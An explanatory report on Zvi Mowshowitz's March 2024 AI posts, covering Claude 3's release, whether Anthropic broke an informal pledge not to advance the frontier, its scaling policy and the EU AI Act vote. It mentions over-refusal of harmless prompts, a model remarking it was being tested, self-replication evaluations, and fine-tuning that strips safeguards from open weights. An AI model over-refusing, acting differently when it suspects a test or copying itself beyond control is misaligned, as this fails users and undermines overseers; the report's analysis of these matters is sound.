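# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI posts of March 2024: Claude 3, the EU AI Act vote, Musk v. OpenAI and Microsoft's hiring from Inflection

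## The blog and its posts of March 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. In March 2024 he published four very long roundups of the week's AI news and half a dozen posts on single subjects. The month's news included Anthropic's release of its Claude 3 models, the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Microsoft's hiring of the leaders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection.

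Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz earned a mathematics degree from Columbia, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. That background shows in his prose, which is full of odds and prices. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose, largely online network of people interested in how to reason well, many of whom worry about AI.

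People who work on AI safety seem to read Mowshowitz mainly because he gets through long documents quickly and then argues with them. In a comment on *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), his write-up of a 285-page study of AI risk, a member of the study's team called the post a service to anyone who wanted more than the executive summary. That same month, a reader shared his piece about a new coding system on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *Breakthrough in AI agents*, and wondered whether to email it to members of the European Parliament. Two anecdotes are little evidence of how much influence he had, but they give an idea of how readers used his posts.

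### How a weekly roundup works

The roundups are numbered and come out on Thursdays. In *AI #57*, Mowshowitz told new readers that the series covers everything going on in AI, from what it can do for people today to the dangers future systems might pose. He doesn't expect many of them to read it all. He bolds the sections he thinks are most important in the table of contents and invites readers to choose what to read.

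"Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's phrase for the everyday practical value of existing AI systems, as distinct from their long-run effects. The first regular heading in each issue is "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Another heading, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", covers the failures. Later headings include "They Took Our Jobs", "The Quest for Sane Regulation" and "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Each issue ends with jokes, under "The Lighter Side".

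The 14 March issue, *AI #55*, is fairly typical. It has 26 headings and roughly 20,000 words, which take well over an hour to read. Mowshowitz called it one of his longest even after cuts, and again resolved to raise his threshold for what to report.

Mowshowitz held two subjects back from the post, Devin and the Gladstone Report. Devin is a coding agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The start-up Cognition had launched it two days earlier. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024), its selling point was that it could complete whole programming jobs, whereas earlier tools only assisted programmers. Mowshowitz had heard promising reports about Devin and wanted to give it a post of its own. The Gladstone Report, which the US State Department had commissioned from the firm Gladstone AI, was too long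 to deal with properly in a busy week.

Much of the text under the headings is by other people. Mowshowitz copies in a post or a whole exchange from X (formerly Twitter) and then responds to it. In AI #55, for instance, he discussed the news that Albania was using OpenAI's GPT-4 to help bring its laws into line with the European Union's. He quoted a user who was appalled that anyone would write laws this way, and replied that any reasonable official would want help with translation and with assessing the effects of a change, but that handing over the whole job with no expert checking it would be madness. More cynically, he added that perhaps it didn't matter much if Albania had no intention of enforcing many of these laws as translated.

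He also works from official and company documents. System cards and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) come up repeatedly in discussions of Anthropic. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests and risks. The RSP, which Anthropic first issued in September 2023, ties the training and release of stronger models to safety measures. To compare models, he often uses Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' blind votes between two answers.

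Mowshowitz writes the roundups fast, which limits their reliability as a record of his opinions, and he is fairly open about this. In *AI #57* he gave probabilities for a list of predictions about Claude 3's influence and labelled them off-the-cuff numbers that he wouldn't bet on. A few sections later he criticised an economics paper at length and mentioned that he had only glanced at it. The posts can also change after publication. In *AI #54* he told readers that he had added a reply from one of his subjects to an earlier piece.

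### The month's posts

These are the AI posts of March 2024 relevant to this report. Most of the dates for single-subject posts come from the copies on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, so the blog's own dates may differ by a day.

- 5 March: *Read the Roon*, a commented record of an argument about whether anyone can still influence the arrival of very powerful AI
- 6 March: *On Claude 3.0*, on Anthropic's new models
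- 7 March: AI #54, "Clauding Along"
- 12 March: *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, on the company's new directors and the return of its chief executive, Sam Altman, to the board
- 14 March: AI #55, "Keep Clauding Along"
- 18 March: *On Devin*
- 21 March: *On the Gladstone Report*, and on the same day AI #56, which led with a new Nvidia chip
- 25 March: *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*
- 28 March: AI #57, "All the AI News That's Fit to Print"

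So the post on Devin came out four days after AI #55, and the one on the Gladstone Report a week after it. The Altman post is a set of notes on a two-hour interview. Mowshowitz thought the notes were worth taking because what Altman knows and how he thinks matter. Mowshowitz found no single revelation in the interview, but many small things that added up.

In AI #57, Mowshowitz welcomed new readers because the *New York Times* had that day published his op-ed on its website, about where the political preferences of AI models come from. He wrote that working with editors who weighed every word had been very different from blogging, and that he hoped to write next time about the risk of extinction. He also said he had dropped his preferred title for the roundup, "AI Doomer Dark Money Astroturf Update", because he thought it unsuitable for new readers.

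Mowshowitz was still using the same format two years later. He published AI #165 on 23 April 2026, exactly 108 weeks after AI #57, so the numbering had kept to one issue a week. Just before it, he published a three-part review of a new Claude model.

### The views he brought to the news

Mowshowitz is very keen on current AI but afraid of the AI that may come next. When the writer Edward Zitron remarked in March 2024 that he had met only one person who used ChatGPT, Mowshowitz was baffled. He wrote in AI #57 that he used language models constantly and regretted not using them more. He was happy for his son to type pointless homework into what he called the magic answer box. Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percent over the decade, which a newspaper presented as bold. Mowshowitz said he would eat his hat if the effect turned out to be that small.

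Mowshowitz fears existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He set out his reasoning most fully in the Gladstone post. In the usual account, which Gladstone AI shared, alignment fails and a capable system ends up with a goal its makers did not intend, then seeks power and resources because they help with almost any goal. Mowshowitz accepts this but thinks it leaves out half the problem. Even if alignment works and every system does what its owner asks, companies and governments will still compete. Those that hand more decisions to AI will do better than those that hold back, so people may give up control a step at a time without anyone meaning harm. In both cases, he considers it unnatural for something smarter and more competitive to stay indefinitely under the control of something less so, and wants people to treat that outcome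 as unlikely until someone shows otherwise.

Mowshowitz could hold this view without thinking disaster was close in 2024. In the Gladstone material, people at AI laboratories estimated a 4 to 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that year. Mowshowitz said such numbers would make no sense for extinction. He put himself at the low end of the range for a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it, with at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage. He also granted that AI progress might soon stall.

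Critics mostly objected to the kind of evidence offered. In *National Review*, Dean Woodley Ball argued that loss of control over AI should be treated as science fiction until there was empirical support for it, and that hurried legislation goes wrong, as the fraud in America's Covid relief programmes had shown. Mowshowitz thought the article was good on the details of regulation, but he rejected the demand to wait for proof because sensible decisions weigh probabilities. He also drew the opposite lesson from Covid relief. He thought it was wasteful, but the American economy then outperformed almost every other, so a flawed policy in time had worked better than a better-designed one that came later. This is a reasonable answer to Ball's point about haste, but a weaker one to his point about evidence, since everyone could see the pandemic, while people disagree about whether AI is an emergency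 at all.

Other opponents think the danger may be real but that nobody can do anything about it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can. At the end of February, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote on X that AGI would arrive even if he, half his colleagues and Altman died, so worrying about it was pointless. Others replied that AGI requires scarce engineers, huge sums of money and a complex supply of hardware, all of which governments could restrict. In *Read the Roon*, Mowshowitz agreed that most people gain nothing by worrying. But he rejected the claim that no one has any influence, and thought Roon in particular had some. He argued that a lack of control over AGI is a reason to try to gain it.

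Two policy positions follow from all this, and both bear on how he read the month's news.

Mowshowitz opposes open weights for future strong models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and releasing them openly lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Anthropic had just published a policy statement suggesting that a developer releasing a dangerous model openly would need to make it resistant to such tampering. Mowshowitz replied in AI #57 that this cannot be done and that every experiment so far had removed the safeguards quickly. He invited anyone who disagreed to prove him wrong. He objected more to open releases of the next generation of models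 and later ones than to the models people could already download.

He also supports limits on the size of training runs. Training is the one-off process that produces a model, while inference is running the finished model to answer questions. Both use compute, or processing power. The compute in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the time. A legal limit would be set as a number of arithmetical operations. One commenter on the Gladstone post calculated that half of Meta's 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for a year at two-thirds of capacity, would put something like 10<sup>27</sup> operations into a single model.

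Mowshowitz made his case for capping the largest training runs in AI #57, in a dispute with the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith had argued from comparative advantage that people would keep their jobs even if machines became far more capable, because the machines' time would be scarce and better spent on other things. When pressed, Smith said that this depended on government capping the share of energy that data centres may use. Mowshowitz took this as agreement that someone must limit compute, which left the question of where. He argued that Smith's cap, which falls on inference, would have to keep computing many times more expensive worldwide, and ordinary uses of AI would suffer. A cap on the largest training runs would leave existing systems cheap and prevent the dangerous ones from being built. He may well be right about the relative cost, but he didn't fully support his claims about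 enforcement, which his own proposal also needs.

The level of the limit is also a problem. Mowshowitz had called Gladstone AI's thresholds too aggressive. The study's team replied that the figures were only worked examples. He conceded that he had missed this, but pointed out that people will treat any published number as a proposal. Other commenters raised what seems to me a harder problem for anyone who favours such limits.

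Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold permits more dangerous models each year. A legal cap would give them more reason to look for such methods. One commenter concluded that a limit meant to last might have to be low enough to rule out GPT-4, which most people would find absurd. Mowshowitz thought the numbers he suggested were about as low as was realistic without much stronger evidence of trouble.

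Mowshowitz does not want governments to regulate AI in general heavily. In AI #57 he said he would gladly sign a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists. The statement called for governments to register training runs above a certain size and for developers to show that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. Most AI development falls well below any such size. The AI Act is broader. One of its categories is the general-purpose AI model, a model that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

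### The field on 1 March 2024

At the start of the month GPT-4 was almost a year old, and no rival had clearly overtaken OpenAI. Google had just announced Gemini 1.5. *Claude 3* (2024), from the newsletter Understanding AI, found that Google's earlier flagship, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trailed GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated version of GPT-4, in several respects. The capabilities frontier, the level of the most capable models available, had therefore stayed roughly where OpenAI put it in March 2023. Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March. Altman later told Lex Fridman, in the interview that Mowshowitz annotated, that GPT-4 "kind of sucks", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*.

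## Claude 3 and whether Anthropic broke a promise

Claude 3 came in three sizes, from largest to smallest Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Opus and Sonnet went on sale on 4 March 2024, and Haiku followed within ten days. In its announcement, which AIwire reprinted as *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company claimed new industry benchmarks "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". That was ordinary marketing for an AI company, but many people who worried about AI, including Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic had promised not to do this.

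### How good Claude 3 was

In *On Claude 3.0*, Mowshowitz put Opus in the same class as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Advanced. He thought Opus might already be the best model for many practical uses, especially coding and creative writing. Most of his figures match those in Anthropic's system card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024).

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | GPQA score | Recall at 200,000 tokens |
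|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | $15 / $75 | 50.4% | 98.3% |
| Sonnet | $3 / $15 | 40.4% | 91.4% |
| Haiku | $0.25 / $1.25 | 33.3% | 91.9% |

A token is a word or a piece of one, and AI developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Willison's *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* listed GPT-4 Turbo on the same day at $10 per million tokens for input and $30 for output. Opus cost two and a half times as much for output. All three Claude 3 models could take in 200,000 tokens at once. Gemini 1.5 could handle a million or more, but Mowshowitz thought 200,000 was enough for most purposes and that reliable recall mattered more than length.

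GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written so that searching the web doesn't help much. Opus's score on it impressed people online more than any other result. Mowshowitz reported about 50% for Opus, or 59% when the model saw five worked examples first, against 65 to 75% for people with PhDs in the field. With five examples, Opus actually scored 53.3%. It reached 59.5% only when Anthropic asked each question 32 times and took the most common answer. Anthropic gave a wider range for the experts, 60 to 80%. GPT-4 had scored 35.7%.

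The comparison with GPT-4 needs more care, because Anthropic took most of its GPT-4 numbers from OpenAI's original report of March 2023. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, the system card lists Opus at 84.9% and GPT-4 at 67%. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that researchers had got higher scores from a newer GPT-4 Turbo. A LessWrong commenter collected those scores and found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test with results for both, by about three points on HumanEval. Nobody had yet tested GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA. Mowshowitz mentioned the footnote but was still impressed.

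He also reported an independent test by Lech Mazur, a LessWrong user, who gave several models 267 of the *New York Times*'s Connections puzzles, in which the player sorts words into hidden groups. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, with partial credit. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Sonnet scored 7.6, about half the score of Google's mid-sized Gemini Pro.

Earlier Claude models had annoyed users by refusing harmless requests. On a set of about two hundred innocent prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Opus. Mowshowitz welcomed the improvement but disliked some of the refusals Anthropic still counted as correct. He thought that lecturing people about legal activities drives them to models with fewer safeguards. He fully approved of Anthropic's decision to publish the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before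 the user types anything. He wanted every developer to do the same, and thought Google would have avoided many of its recent problems with Gemini if it had known outsiders would read its instructions.

The strangest result came from a recall test in which Anthropic's staff hid one sentence in a long pile of unrelated documents and asked a question that only this sentence answered. Opus found the sentence 99.4% of the time. In one case, the sentence was about the best pizza toppings and the documents were about programming and start-ups. Opus answered correctly and added that the sentence was so out of place that someone might have put it there as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention". Mowshowitz considered the model almost certainly not self-aware. But he didn't find it reassuring that the behaviour probably came from human writing in the training data, since nobody can remove every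 example of people noticing their situation. He thought the episode was a good test of whether people change their minds when a developer shows them something worrying.

One of the most striking claims in the post came from a user named An Qu, who reported that Opus had learned to translate Circassian, a language with few speakers, from 5,700 example pairs. Mowshowitz suspected that the training data contained some Circassian, but he still thought the model had learned something from the examples. In AI #55 he reported that An Qu had withdrawn the claim within the week, because Opus had already learned Circassian before it was given the examples.

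On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, Opus started out behind GPT-4 Turbo, the best model OpenAI had on sale. By 14 March, after another 20,000 votes for Opus and Sonnet, it shared first place, which under the site's rules meant that the margins of error overlapped. On 28 March Mowshowitz reported in AI #57 that Opus had moved slightly ahead. The benchmark tables alone wouldn't have suggested that result. He was more impressed by Haiku, which beat everything of similar size and price by a wide margin.

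### What Anthropic had said

Mowshowitz remembered hearing many times that Anthropic would follow closely behind the leaders without pushing the capabilities frontier, but he couldn't find a source when he looked. LessWrong users spent much of the discussion of Claude 3 trying to settle whether Anthropic had made such a promise, but they couldn't find a source either, and no critic produced a written pledge.

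The strongest evidence was a private conversation between Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Moskovitz came away believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer well known in the rationalist community, then disclosed a similar October 2022 conversation with Amodei. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. Claude 1 and Claude 2 had fitted that policy.

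Amodei's public remarks were vaguer. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the rush of the previous winter, but did a lot to stay on the frontier once others had started it. In an earlier interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, he said that developers shouldn't race to build far bigger models than anyone else's. Critics read these remarks as a strong hint that Anthropic meant to stay a little behind. A defender replied that they were consistent with matching GPT-4 a year later.

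Anthropic's own statements from 2023 were mixed. In March it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had held back the first Claude for that reason. Amodei still gives this account, and according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said the aim was to avoid an arms race. But in an investor pitch that leaked that spring, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

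Branwen saw no necessary contradiction, because a company can be far ahead in the laboratory without selling its best model. Others found it hard to believe that investors would put billions into a firm that had promised never to offer a better product than its main rival. One critic argued that if Amodei had told investors he wanted an unbeatable lead and told Moskovitz he wanted no real lead, he had lied to at least one of them.

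People inside the company remembered it differently. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, said he had never understood the plan as a promise to stay behind. He recalled people saying they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, which he took as thoughts about strategy. He attributed the rest to honest miscommunication, passed from person to person. Another participant offered to bet against that explanation after talking to more people, and a third said a different staff member remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger disputed that account of what the staff member had said.

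Amodei probably described something like this policy in private in 2022, since two people who had little else in common gave nearly the same account. It is much less clear whether he meant it as a binding commitment, and the word "meaningfully" can be interpreted in many ways.

### The defences and the reply

Hubinger and others pointed to the RSP, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own required precautions. It limits unsafe scaling but does not forbid the company to lead the field. On this view, Anthropic replaced a loose intention with a written rule, and Claude 3 complied with it. Anthropic tested Opus on five tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help, such as writing a program that copies itself between poorly protected machines. It had set the warning line at passing half the tasks, counting a task as passed if Opus succeeded in at least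 one attempt in ten. Opus failed at least three of the five. It also stayed below the warning lines for biological weapons and hacking, and Anthropic rated the whole family ASL-2, the level for models without signs of catastrophic risk.

Mowshowitz believed this conclusion, though he found the methods fuzzier than he would have liked and the tone remarkably defensive. Several critics of the defence had read the policy in 2023 assuming that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, and nothing in it contradicted that assumption. They thought that if Anthropic had changed its mind, it should have announced the change and explained why.

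A second defence was that Opus barely moved the frontier. GPT-4 was a year old, GPT-4 Turbo did better on many tests, and everyone expected OpenAI to release something stronger soon. One commenter who made this argument on the first day partly withdrew it after using Opus for a day of real work, deciding it had advanced the frontier "at least a little". If the defence is right, Anthropic's advertising was misleading, because it presented Opus as more intelligent than its rivals.

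Another writer on LessWrong defended the release on economic grounds. If OpenAI alone has the best model, it can charge high prices and raise enormous sums from investors. If three companies have equally good models, investors can't tell who will win, each company gets a smaller share, and competition keeps future profits down. More competitors might therefore slow progress towards dangerous AI.

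The argument is clever but has not aged well, because it assumes a roughly fixed supply of capital. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest such offering on record. That figure makes it hard to believe that too many competitors had left the field short of capital. Even if the economics were right, the argument would show only that the release did no harm, while most of the critics were asking whether Anthropic had been honest.

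Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong writer, made that point to the defenders directly. He thought they were treating the absence of an explicit commitment as settling the question, as though it didn't matter that Anthropic had given people a false impression and benefited from it. Anthropic did benefit, because some engineers choose where to work, and some donors and researchers choose whom to help, partly based on which company is not racing.

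In AI #55 Mowshowitz sided with Arnold. He argued that the whole case for Anthropic depends on its honouring the spirit of its commitments, and that the RSP is worth little if Anthropic will honour only the letter. This is the most important argument in the dispute, because the RSP left so much to judgment. When a model crossed a warning line, for example, one of Anthropic's first steps was to analyse whether the test had been too cautious. The policy did not explain who would do the analysis or how, and Anthropic stood to lose a great deal of money if the test was right. The dispute over Claude 3 was about whether outsiders, who had to rely on Anthropic's judgment, could trust it.

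AI #55 also reported a vote among LessWrong users on a list of statements about Anthropic. Voters strongly agreed that its staff had implied they would not advance the frontier, but split on whether anyone had made a commitment. They also strongly agreed that Anthropic had sped up the arrival of AGI and planned to push the frontier in future. A majority still thought the world was better off because the company existed. Mowshowitz gave no vote counts and the voters were self-selected, so the results are a rough guide to opinion on one forum. They do suggest that many people who felt misled had not turned against Anthropic.

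### How Mowshowitz's verdict changed

On 6 March, Mowshowitz wrote that Claude 3 advanced the frontier, since it was the best model for at least some purposes. But he considered it expensive and at most a modest improvement on GPT-4 and Gemini, so he thought Anthropic was "not flagrantly violating" whatever policy it had. He thought an ideal Anthropic would have held back somewhat more, but he objected mainly to how the company had communicated. He wrote that it might have kept to its exact words but had clearly put a lot of effort into implying something untrue. He added that his main reaction on first hearing of Anthropic's founding had been dismay at another AI lab. The next day, in AI #54, he wrote that the model was impressive enough to seem to break "at least the spirit" of past commitments.

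At the end of *On Claude 3.0*, Mowshowitz planned to put his questions to both Gemini and Claude for a while, and guessed that he would end up preferring Gemini. By 28 March, three weeks later, most of his daily use was Opus. He took this as a sign that "yes, they did advance the frontier", a point on which he had earlier hedged. He made the remark while criticising Anthropic's new policy statement, which he thought put so much emphasis on not burdening business that he struggled to see the company as the good guys on existential risk.

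Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic's honesty hardly changed in those weeks, but his estimate of how good Claude 3 was did. One writer's habits are weak evidence of a model's quality, although the Arena votes were consistent with his new estimate.

### Whether the release hurried OpenAI

Mowshowitz also wrote on 6 March that OpenAI was now under much more pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, or failing that, something like a GPT-4.5. He implied that he thought Anthropic had sped things up.

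OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-4o in May, ten weeks after Claude 3. GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI made it available to free users, which it may have done because it was worried about losing customers. But GPT-4o was not the leap Mowshowitz had in mind. GPT-4.5 arrived in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, seventeen months after Claude 3. If Anthropic's release led OpenAI to release those models sooner, the effect is not visible from outside. OpenAI also probably had GPT-4o well under way by March, and it was worried about Google too.

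In AI #57, Mowshowitz relayed a suggestion that Haiku might instead slow the race, because such a good and cheap small model would hurt weaker companies and discourage their investors. He agreed that Haiku had made it harder for those companies to offer anything of value.

What Anthropic did next is better evidence of its intentions. In June 2024 it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that ran at twice the speed of Opus for a fifth of the price. Anthropic again claimed new industry benchmarks, in graduate-level reasoning, general knowledge and coding. After that, nobody could defend the company by saying it was only catching up with a year-old model.

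### Later commitments and the delay of 2026

Later disputes have been about written promises, which are easier to judge because the texts can be compared. The 2023 RSP committed Anthropic to defining ASL-4 standards before going ahead with ASL-3 models. When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, a critic reported that Anthropic had dropped this commitment in a later version of the policy. The web page listing the policy's changes didn't highlight the removal, though a marked-up PDF linked from the page showed it. The critics of March 2024 had feared this sort of thing.

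A larger change followed in 2026. Anthropic had originally promised to delay developing or releasing models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which relies on a report by Axios, describes a new exception under which the company would hold such a model back only until it "no longer believe[s]" it has a significant lead. A rival catching up would then be a reason to proceed, which is close to the reverse of the policy Moskovitz and Branwen thought they had heard about, in which Anthropic would wait for others to go first.

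Then, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage. The delay runs from November to January and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

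The announcement came while Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), and the company's shares rose on the news. The announcement is the clearest case so far of Anthropic accepting a setback that no rule seems to have forced on it, so it supports those who trusted the company's intentions. But the benefit may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

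In AI #55 Mowshowitz had quoted Metaculus, a forecasting site, which gave a 4% chance that any laboratory would pause scaling for safety reasons before 2026. The question covered a pause of any length, so the six-week delay might well have counted if it had come in time. It began more than ten months after the deadline, so it doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong. The LessWrong voters, who had set no deadline, saw a substantial chance that Anthropic would one day pause and might even ask others to do so. Amodei still rejects the word "pause", and Ortutay quotes him calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But in the same essay he asked for the whole industry to slow down, and for rules that would block the training of models whose abilities had outrun their safety measures.

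## The European Parliament's vote on the AI Act

On 13 March 2024, nine days after Claude 3 came out, the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Union had spent almost three years on the Act. AI companies would have no power to change its rules, whereas Anthropic had written its own safety policy and could rewrite it. The member states' governments still had to endorse the text in the Council, where their ministers vote.

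### What the Parliament approved

Most of the Act regulates how people use AI. It bans some uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Police may use live facial recognition only for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person, and need authorisation first.

The Act classes a longer list of uses as high-risk, including hiring, education, banking, border control and critical infrastructure. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of systems used in these areas, keep logs and ensure that humans oversee them. People can demand an explanation when such a system makes a decision that affects their rights. The Act also imposes transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

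The rules for general-purpose AI models, by contrast, apply to the model itself, whatever anyone uses it for. All developers of such models have some basic duties, and those whose models have "systemic risk", roughly the potential for serious harm on a large scale, have more. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 3,200 chips would reach the threshold in about 90 days.

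Under the AI Act, a company that trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a competitor that uses 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> must both write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The competitor must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, test its model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If both companies release their weights under a free licence, only the developer of the smaller model is exempt from some of the paperwork. The competitor can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to the smaller model if it is unusually capable.

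The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers who train models above its compute threshold, but doesn't forbid such models. The limit on training runs that Mowshowitz favours would forbid them.

Compute is a crude measure of danger. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) contrasts it with Stanford's own proposal, which focused on a model's demonstrated effect on the market. *The EU AI Act*, a defence of the law on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is somewhat arbitrary. California chose 10<sup>26</sup>, but every frontier model now exceeds both thresholds, so the choice makes little difference to the leading companies.

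### What Mowshowitz made of it

Mowshowitz covered the vote the next day in AI #55. He had read only part of the Act, and said he still hoped to find time to explain exactly what was in it. He commented mostly on a speech announcing the result. He didn't name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of the two members who had steered the Act through the Parliament. The European Parliament quotes Tudorache using nearly the same words in the debate.

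Tudorache said the Act had tied AI to the fundamental values of European societies and nudged it in a direction where humans control the technology. Mowshowitz despaired of societies that could seriously make the claim about values on the basis of this law. He was glad that someone had raised the problem of human control, but added, "unfortunately I have partially read the bill".

It's a good joke but a thin criticism, because he didn't say which provisions fell short. The Act does address loss of control. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, includes models that escape human intentions and models that copy themselves in its list of systemic risks. Grimm, in *Let Europeans use AI*, attacks the high-risk rules but wants to keep the systemic-risk ones, since they cover only the most powerful systems and are meant to prevent the worst outcomes. Those rules are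 close to what Mowshowitz says he wants. He could reasonably have found them too weak, but he didn't discuss them.

The speech ended with a warning that AGI was coming and would raise "ethical, moral and yes existential questions". Henri Thunberg, whom Mowshowitz quoted, gave a 25% chance that "existential" referred to something like extinction and thought it more likely meant questions about what it is to be human. Mowshowitz roughly agreed. He thought a speaker who understood the danger would have chosen different words and would not have presented the Act as a central answer to it.

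The rest of the speech supports Mowshowitz's reading, since Tudorache's examples were schools, labour markets, democracy and warfare. But Tudorache also said that much work lay ahead beyond the Act, so he wasn't claiming to have solved everything. And one politician's grasp of extinction risk is weak evidence of what the law requires.

Mowshowitz does not seem to have published a full reading of the Act afterward, although he has written so much since then that a later roundup could contain one.

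### Whether a country could have vetoed the Act

In the same passage, Mowshowitz remarked that the real obstacle was "country vetoes, not the vote", but no country had a veto. The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. To block a law, at least four states with more than 35% of the population must withhold their support.

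He was right that governments had been the greater threat. Germany, France and Italy had all had doubts about the Act, and because they have almost half the EU's population, they needed only one more country to block it. But Verfassungsblog (2024) reported that the member states' representatives had backed the final text on 2 February, nearly six weeks before the Parliament voted, and that this had dispelled fears that the three governments would oppose it. The Council formally adopted the Act in May, and it came into force on 1 August 2024.

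### The case for the law and its cost

Brando Benifei, the Italian socialist who shared responsibility for the Act with Tudorache, called it the world's first binding law on AI. He told the European Parliament that the law would reduce risks, create opportunities, combat discrimination and protect workers and citizens. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, said Europe could "set the tone worldwide and lead responsibly", according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024).

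Tudorache also wanted the EU to promote its model of AI governance abroad. Mowshowitz particularly disliked that ambition. He thought the EU had a habit of telling others what to do in ways it should know were wrong.

A week later, two readers argued in the comments on AI #56 about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The first was tired of the constant attacks on it. He argued that privacy matters even when protecting it makes people less productive, and that Americans had quickly discovered the value of privacy when TikTok was the company collecting the data.

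The second reader accepted that privacy was worth something but asked whether it was worth the marginal cost. Each rule may be sensible alone, but enough of them can make an industry uncompetitive. He proposed a "regulatory budget", under which a government would adopt only the few rules that do the most good. He thought the United States had ended up with something like this by accident, through political deadlock and lobbying. He acknowledged that the results weren't all good, since the country still had no federal carbon tax. The first reader mostly agreed about the costs but said most Europeans accepted them in exchange for protection.

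This is a better argument than the usual complaint that regulation kills innovation, and it applies to the AI Act even though neither reader was discussing it. The Act has rules for thousands of hiring and banking systems as well as rules for a handful of very large models, and a government with a limited budget would have to choose between them.

### Staffing the AI Office

The AI Office, a new part of the Commission, would supervise the large models. In AI #55, Mowshowitz shared its openings for a technology specialist and an administrative assistant, which he thought were a good opportunity for anyone able to take one. He was less impressed by the timetable, which put interviews in late spring and the start date in autumn.

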